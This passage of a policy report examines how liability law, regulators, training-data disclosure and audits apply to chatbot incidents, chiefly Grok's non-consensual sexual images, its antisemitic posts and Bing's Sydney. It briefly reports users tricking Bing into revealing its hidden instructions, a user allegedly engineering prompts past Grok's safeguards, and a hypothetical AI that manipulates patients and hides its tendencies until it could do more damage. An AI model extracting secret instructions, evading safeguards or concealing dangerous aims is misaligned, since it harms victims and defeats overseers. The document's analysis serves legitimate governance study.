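In the United States, women are bringing a proposed class action, in which a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. This seems the only practical way to sue over an incident that involved millions of images, since few victims could afford their own case. In July 2026, a federal judge in California let the women remain anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September, xAI failed to have the case paused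 or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides who was responsible, but the first matters because liability deters a company only if victims are willing to sue, and many would not if suing attached their names to the images.

Another proposed class action alleges, more seriously, that xAI knowingly let Grok create sexual images of children and then trained it further on those outputs, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the claimants proved this, part of the fault would lie in the training data, something nobody had shown in January. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported that two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images in November 2026.

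xAI has sued a South Carolina man who already faces criminal charges, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It wants damages and a permanent ban, and says he engineered prompts to defeat its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was defending itself elsewhere against claims that the developer is responsible. The two positions are compatible in principle, because a court can hold both a user and a company liable for the same harm. But xAI's account of a user working to defeat its safeguards does not fit what happened in January, when people could simply ask Grok's public account to put a stranger in a bikini.

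### Harm too large to compensate

Safety researchers who favour liability worry mainly about harm that no company could pay for. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a law review article, identifies two obstacles to addressing such harm through the courts.

One obstacle is that negligence, the main route to liability for this kind of harm in existing American law, requires a claimant to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Courts would not count refraining from building or releasing the system as one. If a developer carries out all the standard tests and a criminal then gets around its safeguards and runs a huge fraud, Weil expects the victims to lose in court, even if the engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

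Weil proposes strict liability, which American courts already impose for "abnormally dangerous" activities. People who use dynamite or keep a tiger have to pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Weil would treat the development of the most capable AI systems the same way. Unlike in ordinary product liability, the claimant would not have to show a defect in the system.

Strict liability does not remove the other obstacle, that some damage awards are uncollectable. No one can sue after human extinction. A disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so the company would have no financial incentive to keep the death toll at one million rather than ten million. The company can usually pay damages for an individual death, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to prevent that death.

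Weil proposes dealing with uncollectable awards through punitive damages, which courts impose on top of compensation. They would apply when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, a system recruiting patients for a drug trial manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The patients can sue for their injuries. But nobody intended the deception, and a more capable system might hide such tendencies until it could do far more damage, so the company would also pay for that wider risk.

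The amount depends on how many of these near misses occur for every catastrophe:

extra damages per near miss = cost of the catastrophe ÷ near misses per catastrophe

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. If the company paid only after the catastrophe, it would face 1% of the cost. The table, which leaves out ordinary compensation, shows what changes when the company also pays for near misses.

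| Near misses per catastrophe | Extra damages needed for each | Most the company could pay for each | Share of the risk it would bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 10 | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |

Weil acknowledges that the scheme therefore works only if near misses are common, and suggests that if they turn out to be rare, governments may need a system of prior approval like the one for medicines. Anyone who expects a dangerous AI to hide its intentions until it could succeed should also expect few near misses, and so has a reason to prefer licensing to liability.

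The chatbot incidents would not have triggered these punitive damages, with the possible exception of the death in Florida. Safety writers found Sydney the most ominous incident, but it caused no compensable injury, so there would be no lawsuit in which a court could award them. Grok's images did injure people, but an image editor that follows users' instructions reveals little about the risk of catastrophe. In the Florida case, Weil's formula would probably add little, because Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and checking users' ages would not. Weil also concedes that companies might learn to eliminate the near misses without reducing the underlying danger.

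Other writers on catastrophic risk would use liability differently. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that Weil's damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It also argues that courts would struggle to find harms that reliably accompany catastrophic risk, and that the resulting awards would be too noisy a signal to guide developers. It proposes that government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers risk-based fees, which would help fund safety research.

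*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model. It proposes making developers alone strictly liable for defined AI disasters, and capping the amount so that insurers would be willing to cover it. Weil replies that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophe. That seems right about the incentives lawsuits create, since a company has no reason to fear losses above the cap. The case for the cap is that insurers would monitor the developers they cover, which they can do only if they are willing to sell the insurance.

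Researchers also disagree about how much courts should do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability makes developers bear the risks they create without requiring a regulator to know which precautions work. The chatbot incidents support the gap-filling view, at least for now, because they have led to only one substantive ruling in the more than three years since Sydney, and the judge chose to leave the hardest question open.

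### New liability laws

The European Union is about to make claims considerably easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and several guides still repeat it, but a correction of 7 May 2026, included in the consolidated text, changed it.

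The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so European claimants will not need Judge Conway's distinction to bring a claim, nor will they have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Medically recognised psychological injury counts as harm, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A user who became seriously ill after Sydney's threats might therefore have a claim, but fright alone would not be enough. Under the directive's preamble, an invasion of privacy does not trigger liability by itself, which would exclude many of the women in Grok's images.

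Companies can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This defence resembles Microsoft's account of Sydney, but Microsoft would find it difficult to prove because users in India had apparently found the defect by chatting with Sydney. Countries may also exclude the defence, as Finland does.

None of the incidents falls under the new rules, because they all happened before the start date. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the rules may cover an older product if it is substantially modified after that date. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, which are updated constantly, though courts will have to decide whether rewriting a system prompt counts as a substantial modification.

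The rules will also take effect unevenly. Member states have to write them into national law by 9 December. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that three had finished, twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken only initial steps and five had made no known public progress. A directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a country has written it into law, so claimants in the slower countries may have to wait.

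The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, so Europe has no companion law for harms that fall outside product liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for one after incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before any commercial release. A law that covers only products on the market or in service might not cover the incidents during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving the directive.

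Some American bills would expand AI developers' liability, while others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products in federal law and let injured people sue on that basis. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June of that year, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. On 30 September 2026, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main example was cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, which are closer to what the safety researchers feared than to anything Sydney or Grok did.

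## Enforcement of existing law tested against the incidents

Anyone who sues a chatbot company for damages must show an injury that the law compensates. Regulators and prosecutors often do not have to, because they act for the public. This is one reason many ethics researchers want governments to enforce existing laws, which they argue can address much of the harm that chatbots cause without a new AI law.

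American officials made the same argument in the spring after Sydney. On 25 April 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department's civil rights division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued a joint statement. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal agencies issue joint statement on potential for unlawful bias and discrimination* (2023) quotes the statement's central claim, that existing legal authorities "apply to the use of automated systems". The agencies were mainly concerned with software that helps decide who gets a loan, a home or a job. But the CFPB also promised a paper on banks' chatbots, which it had already seen hinder customers.

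The FTC turned to chatbots in general on 1 May with Atleson's post *The Luring Test*. The post opens with the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates a man into freeing it, and warns companies against using AI to manipulate customers. Computer Weekly quotes Atleson's complaint that many chatbots "are effectively built to persuade", because they answer confidently even when the answer is fiction.

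### The laws that authorities use

Consumer protection law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal version, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. NYU's *FTC Warns Companies about Generative AI* (2023) noted that the FTC had previously focused on deception and was now stressing unfairness too. The difference matters because an unfairness case does not depend on what the company promised.

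Data protection law governs the use of personal information, which includes photographs of identifiable people. A company needs a lawful reason to use this information and, in Europe, must also keep it accurate.

Platform law covers services where people share or search for material. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and Britain's Online Safety Act imposes similar duties.

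Criminal law forbids making or possessing sexual images of children and, in many countries, sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. In Britain, these offences apply whether a camera or an AI system produced the image.

### Sydney

No authority appears to have taken action against Microsoft over Sydney, and an American case would have been difficult. Under FTC policy since 1980, emotional distress alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Atleson was worried about manipulation for commercial gain, but Sydney was not selling anything to Kevin Roose.

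A deception case would have depended on what Microsoft told its users. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's current approach to such cases. A company that deliberately makes a system less accurate may have to disclose this prominently. If the system makes things up because of the limits of the technology, the errors alone do not break the law, but the company must not mislead people about how likely they are. Sydney's behaviour looks more like a limit of the technology than a deliberate choice. The FTC would therefore have had to show that Microsoft knew more about the problem than it admitted, and could have started with the complaints from India.

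An investigation could have been valuable even without a penalty. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, and most of what remains unclear about Sydney is in company records. The incident therefore gives some direct support to enforcement as a way to expose what happened, though no agency seems to have tried it.

### Grok's posts

Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Donald Trump fits the FTC's description of deliberately reduced accuracy well. The edit behind the "white genocide" remarks in May also fits if somebody inserted it to make Grok give a scripted answer. xAI removed both instructions quickly, so an enforcement case would have barely shortened either incident. A duty to disclose such instructions might have deterred whoever added them.

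The fastest official response to Grok's posts of July 2025 came from a Turkish court. On 9 July, the day after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the court ordered a block on some of its posts because they insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, which is a crime in Turkey, and not because of anything Grok said about Hitler. Prosecutors in Ankara also opened an investigation. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that Poland would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's crude remarks about Polish politicians, including the prime minister. The Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, said it was in touch with X. None of these actions appears to have led to a fine.

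The Turkish order shows the risk of judging enforcement by its speed. The court acted within a day because Turkish law protects the president from insult, and few advocates of chatbot regulation would regard that law as a model. In the United States, Grok's antisemitic posts were mostly lawful speech, so no regulator could simply have ordered X to remove them.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, has since tried a gentler approach to hateful posts in general. On 15 May 2026 it accepted X's promise to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported that X had met its targets by October, but that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X handled such material. Faster review might shorten a repeat of the July 2025 incident but would not prevent one, because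 review begins only after somebody has seen the post and complained.

### Grok's images in Britain

Existing law fits Grok's image editor much better, because the editor harmed identifiable people and some of the images were plainly illegal. Ofcom (2026) describes itself as one of the first regulators in the world to act. It contacted X on 5 January, a week after X released the editor, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* confirms that, before then, the regulator had never issued a notice of contravention to X or xAI over AI-generated intimate images.

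The rules that X may have broken had applied since March 2025. They require a platform to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom demanded information from X and announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts they controlled.

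Nine months later, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that the regulator found a fault in X's age checks that let some unverified accounts reach pornography. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom then dropped that part of the inquiry to concentrate on illegal content. The repair is a benefit of the investigation, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

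The British law also has a serious gap. If Grok posts an altered photograph on X, the Online Safety Act applies because other users can see it. If the separate Grok app makes the same picture for one person without searching the internet, the Act generally does not apply unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the service has to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. X's own restrictions in January had not covered the Grok app either.

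Data protection law partly fills this gap. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into both X and xAI. It covers how the companies developed and released Grok, and whether they used people's data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards.

### Grok's images elsewhere

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says it will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. It will also examine whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before releasing features that would critically affect those risks. This duty resembles the pre-release testing that safety researchers want, and it was already law when X released the editor.

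Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X could not lawfully leave Grok out, because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so a serious assessment would have had significant problems to report. If Vergnolle is right, EU law already required X to consider this misuse in advance, but nobody enforced that requirement in time.

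The Commission could fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Euronews (2026), but it had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) mentions regulatory action in Indonesia and Malaysia, which acted more abruptly and temporarily blocked Grok in the second week of January.

Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion sooner than Ofcom or the Commission. On 11 June, the commissioner found that the images had broken the law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). A day later, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that seemed to confirm this. Canadian privacy commissioners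 have historically had no power to fine companies, so such a finding mostly adds pressure.

Ireland's data protection authority has intervened earlier in Grok's development. Gerke reports in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that the authority provisionally stopped X from using third parties' personal data to train Grok. Such an order might affect what later versions of the model learn, but it would do little about the image editor, whose main fault lay in product design.

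French prosecutors have treated the matter as a possible crime and searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. By March they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. If they prove this, the claim that users alone were responsible would be very hard to defend.

### The Virginia and Oregon suits

The American cases rely on state consumer protection law. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies formerly called xAI. Both states accuse the companies of misleading people about their safeguards against sexual images made without consent (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

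A deception claim largely avoids the argument about whether Grok or its users made the images, because it concerns what the company told the public. A state could treat xAI's terms of service, which forbid undressing real people, as a false assurance about the product. But a company can protect itself from such claims by promising less.

Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice. This claim is harder to win, but it addresses the product's design, which was the clearest failure. The company replied that users had deliberately bypassed its safeguards and that it had since tightened them.

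Virginia's law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's allows up to $25,000, so the total depends on how many violations a court counts. For 1,000 wilful violations, the maximum would be $2.5 million in Virginia and $25 million in Oregon, which is very little for a company of SpaceX's size. For a million, it would be $2.5 billion and $25 billion. Oregon has asked the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic as a separate violation. Both states also want court orders to stop the violations, which could require changes to the product whatever the penalties.

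### How long enforcement took

X released the image editor on 29 December 2025. The table counts the days from then.

| Date | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | 7 | Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 or 9 January | 10 or 11 | X limits image creation to paying users |
| 12 January | 14 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | 16 | X adds technical limits on undressing real people |
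| 26 January | 28 | The European Commission opens its investigation |
| 3 February | 36 | Britain's data protection regulator opens its investigation |
| 11 June | 164 | Canada's privacy commissioner finds a violation |
| 23 November | 329 | Virginia and Oregon sue |
| 3 December | 339 | The European Commission's case remains undecided |

No authority appears to have fined the company over the images in these eleven months.

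X introduced its first restriction after Ofcom had contacted the company and ministers had complained, but before Ofcom opened its formal investigation. The prospect of enforcement may therefore have shortened the incident. Bad publicity may have too, and the dates don't show how much either contributed.

Formal procedure was too slow to limit the damage. The 4.4 million images that Conger and colleagues counted in the nine days after Musk's posts all predate Ofcom's investigation. A regulator would have had to act within a few days or, better, before the release to prevent many of them. The Consumer Federation of America first requested an investigation in August 2025, 136 days before X released the editor. An investigation that autumn might not have prevented the scandal, but it would have given xAI a strong reason to check what its next image tool could do.

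### Consumer law and the development of AI

Attorneys general have also used consumer protection law against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. OpenAI says many rival products lack its protections for young users.

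The states are copying New Mexico's successful case against Meta. A jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later added $567 million. Old consumer laws can therefore be expensive for a technology company, although New Mexico took years to win.

These suits go well beyond harm to users. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as part of a false picture of safety. The states also raise the danger of AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A court could establish fairly easily whether OpenAI kept its pledge,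 but deciding whether a self-improving model was aligned would be much harder because researchers have no agreed test for that.

Public Citizen, which led the letters against federal use of Grok, took this approach further on 12 November 2026, when it and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

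If the non-profits won, a judge would use a law meant to protect consumers and competitors to impose something like the pause that safety researchers requested in 2023. A win seems unlikely, because California's unfair competition law requires private claimants to have lost money or property themselves because of the practice, and a group worried about a future catastrophe may have lost neither. The court would also have to weigh a harm that has not happened against benefits that people already enjoy. The executives' warnings are evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but they do not establish how large it is.

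The chatbot incidents were failures of released products, so they do little to help the non-profits. Grok's images directly support the kind of suit that Virginia and Oregon brought, but the incidents are at best weak, indirect evidence for this one.

### Slow cases, missing laws and political pressure

Critics of relying on existing law can point to how slowly the European Commission enforces it. Its €120 million fine against X in December 2025, for misleading blue checkmarks and other breaches unrelated to Grok's images, followed a two-year investigation. At that pace, the Commission would decide on Grok in January 2028. Its case against Meta over scam advertisements has been even slower, beginning in April 2024 and producing only preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

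Collecting fines can be just as difficult. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom director Griffiths (2026) reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million. Only two companies had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the fined services were small and based abroad, and Griffiths expects bigger companies to pay more reliably.

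Ofcom defends the pace of its cases by arguing that a fair process produces decisions that survive appeal. New laws are not necessarily quicker. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps took effect eleven months after the Grok scandal. When an American state passed its own law against nudified images, xAI sued the state on free-speech grounds, as Rochefort (2026) reported in July in *xAI attaque en justice l'État*.

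Duties to assess risk may also make cases easier to prove. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) explains that the Commission penalised the shopping site Temu partly because its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu itself. If X left Grok out of its assessments altogether, the Commission should have a fairly simple case on that point, without needing to prove who was responsible for each image.

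Giving regulators emergency powers is a more promising answer to delay. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service only while a breach continues, and even a temporary order requires almost as much evidence as a permanent one. Griffiths suggested a new power to make a company take interim action when there is an urgent risk of serious harm. In January 2026 such a power might have let Ofcom suspend the image editor on X within days. Parliament would have to amend the Online Safety Act to create this power, so the proposal does not quite support the claim that existing law is enough. But it is a much smaller change than a new system for regulating AI models.

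Emergency powers would not help where no law applies, and probably none applied to Sydney's threats. Supporters of enforcement can reply that another law often covers part of the problem, as data protection law does for the Grok app, but they have no good answer in Sydney's case.

Enforcement also depends on governments' willingness to act. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it was supporting X's attempt to have a European court annul the €120 million fine. Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on Europe to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. The Commission has not given way entirely. Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) that it intends to defend the fine. In July, BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reported that the Commission had accepted X's plan for correcting breaches.

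Dividing authority among many enforcers offers some protection against political pressure. The attorneys general who sued over Grok are Democrats, while seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, so neither party can easily shield a favoured company everywhere. A licensing system might be more vulnerable, because a single national agency would make the decisions and the government in power would usually choose its leaders.

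## Data documentation and audits tested against the incidents

Regulators and courts need evidence about chatbots, and the companies that make them hold most of it. Data documentation and audits are two ways to obtain it. Ethics researchers often propose them together, but the incidents support audits much more strongly. A record of training data would have explained little about Sydney or Grok, while a fairly simple audit could have stopped Grok's image editor before its release.

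### Datasheets, model cards and "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it performs. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it and who will maintain it. For a collection of web pages, they would have to state whether it contains offensive text and whether the writers had consented.

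A model card does the same job for a finished model, and breaks down the model's test results by characteristics such as race, gender and age. Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, told US senators that Google rewarded staff for launching things, so Mitchell and colleagues created the format to turn ethical practice into a document that staff could launch.

The 2021 Stochastic Parrots paper recommended that developers collect only as much data as they have the resources to document. It argued that a company training a model on more text than anybody can examine does not know what the model has absorbed. If the model then harms somebody, the company cannot trace the harm to its source, and the injured person cannot hold anyone accountable.

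This argument is strongest if knowing the data lets people predict a model's behaviour, and Mitchell believes it often does. In 2015, Mitchell showed an early system photographs of a huge explosion that had injured dozens of people, and it generated a comment about how great the scene was, because its training data leaned towards cheerful remarks. But Mitchell also told the senators that no mature science yet connects what goes into a model with what comes out.

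Data documentation can show what a model might be able to produce, but not whether a particular product will produce it. Grok had presumably already learned from plenty of antisemitic text when it was criticising "antisemitic myths", before the July 2025 update, after which it praised Hitler.

### What companies must disclose about training data

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, a six-page form that asks about the model, the types of data and their sources, and how the company handled copyright restrictions and illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. Older models have until August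 2027. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (State of California, 2024) lists twelve items for developers to document, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them.

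Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training content in Europe. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five, none from the major developers. The prospect of fines probably encouraged publication. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one.

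Most of the summaries are poor. The lab grades them from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. One summary from the small developer Pleias earned A+ on both, but no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ on either.

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, got a C on both for Grok 4.5. In SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated in August, the company discloses that it used more than 10 trillion fragments of text and more than a billion images, including posts and pictures from X. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, the company names only X and otherwise lists broad categories, such as educational and government sites. Nobody could learn from this what share of the text came from X or how much of it was hateful.

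Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that laws requiring training dataset transparency will not produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning that shape AI systems stay hidden.

xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, the day X released Grok's image editor. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the company's appeal on 18 November but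 had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

The law's defenders include groups concerned with both safety and ethics. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a joint brief from AI researchers, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that a ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws. Safety researchers have their own reason to worry about the case, because those laws might include ones that make developers publish safety information.

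xAI's European summary weakens its complaint about trade secrets, since the company found a way to describe its data without giving much away. But one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is a fair question about a law whose list of items is open-ended.

### What documentation would have shown

Neither law was in force at the time of the Tay and Sydney incidents or Grok's posts of May and July 2025. Even if both had been, they would have revealed little about what caused the incidents.

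Tay would have been awkward to document because it picked up language from strangers after its release. Writing down that anonymous Twitter users would supply the data might have alerted Microsoft to the danger, even if it never published the documentation.

A summary of Sydney's training data would probably have confirmed that the model had learned from a lot of web text, including some fiction. This would be consistent with Karnofsky's guess that Sydney was acting out a kind of story it had seen in training. But ChatGPT had presumably learned from similar text and behaved better. A model card would have been more useful if it had disclosed how the companies fine-tuned the model and how long the test conversations ran. Microsoft's public account includes neither fact.

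Documentation would have identified X as a source of training text but would not have revealed the immediate cause of Grok's posts in July 2025. In a statement reproduced in *Groks instructies*, xAI attributed the failure to outdated code that was "independent of the underlying language model". The EU form has no field for a chatbot's instructions, and California's list does not mention them. California requires new documentation when an update materially changes how a system performs, and a new system prompt might qualify, but the company would still only have to describe its training data.

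Data records could matter more in the lawsuit that accuses xAI of training Grok on sexual images of children that Grok had made. SpaceXAI says that it may train on users' interactions with Grok and that it filters out potentially illegal material. These statements don't show whether the allegation is true, but an investigator with access to the data might be able to check it.

### Publishing the system prompt

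xAI traced the July posts to three lines of instructions, so the obvious thing to disclose is the system prompt. After the "white genocide" remarks in May 2025, the company began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps a dated record of every change to a file. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* counts xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies that had made their prompts public by then.

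Publishing Grok's prompts let outsiders see some of the changes xAI made to them. Before the worst posts of 8 July, anybody could read xAI's new instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. A week later, xAI tried to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison found the revised prompt on GitHub and quoted the new line, which required "independent analysis".

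But the published record was incomplete. Willison reported that one of the three lines xAI blamed for the July posts, the instruction to be blunt, was missing from the published history, and he urged xAI to update that history automatically instead of manually. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, noted that after May xAI had asked people to trust it mainly because it published its prompts. In 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products, so xAI had presumably stopped publishing its prompts or no longer met Willison's standard.

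A law could require companies to publish every standing instruction automatically when it takes effect, and let a regulator compare the published version with the live one. This would probably have exposed the May 2025 edit quickly, whereas users had to guess at it from strange remarks about baseball. It would also have revealed the three lines in July, but few readers would have expected an instruction to reply "just like a human" to contribute to praise of Hitler. Disclosure might therefore have shortened both incidents, but preventing them would have required someone to test the new instructions.

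Keeping system prompts secret offers limited protection, even if companies object that publishing them makes a chatbot easier to manipulate. Users tricked Bing's chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions, including one to keep the name Sydney secret. The Grok incidents of May and July directly support disclosing system prompts but provide hardly any support for publishing summaries of training data.

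### Kinds of audit

In an internal audit, staff who did not build the product examine it. They may see everything, but their managers can ignore them. In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outside firm, which gets some access but may want to be hired again. In an adversarial audit, outsiders investigate without the company's cooperation, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did when it examined 20,000 of Grok's images. xAI could not soften the findings, but the Center could study only what Grok had already posted.

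Audits of a model, a product and a company can also find different problems. An audit of Grok's underlying model would probably have missed the posts of July 2025, because the immediate fault was in the instructions given to the model. An audit of the product could have caught the problems with the image editor. Auditors would have had to examine the companies themselves to find the Indian complaints about Sydney, or to check whether xAI really reviewed changes to its prompts after May 2025.

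An audit before release can prevent harm, but it soon goes out of date. xAI's instructions to Grok caused trouble in February, May and July 2025, so an audit passed in January would have offered little assurance by the summer. A continuing audit, with tests repeated after each important change, suits such a product better.

### Who audits, and who can stop a release

On the ethics side, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that outside auditors need effective ways to take part in oversight, including access to the systems they examine. They also warned that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. Many ethics researchers want the people a system affects to help decide what auditors look for. Mitchell suggests that developers and auditors fill in a chart of a system's users and the people it affects, covering both intended and unintended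 uses. Anyone filling in that chart for Grok's image editor could hardly have overlooked malicious users or the women in other people's photographs.

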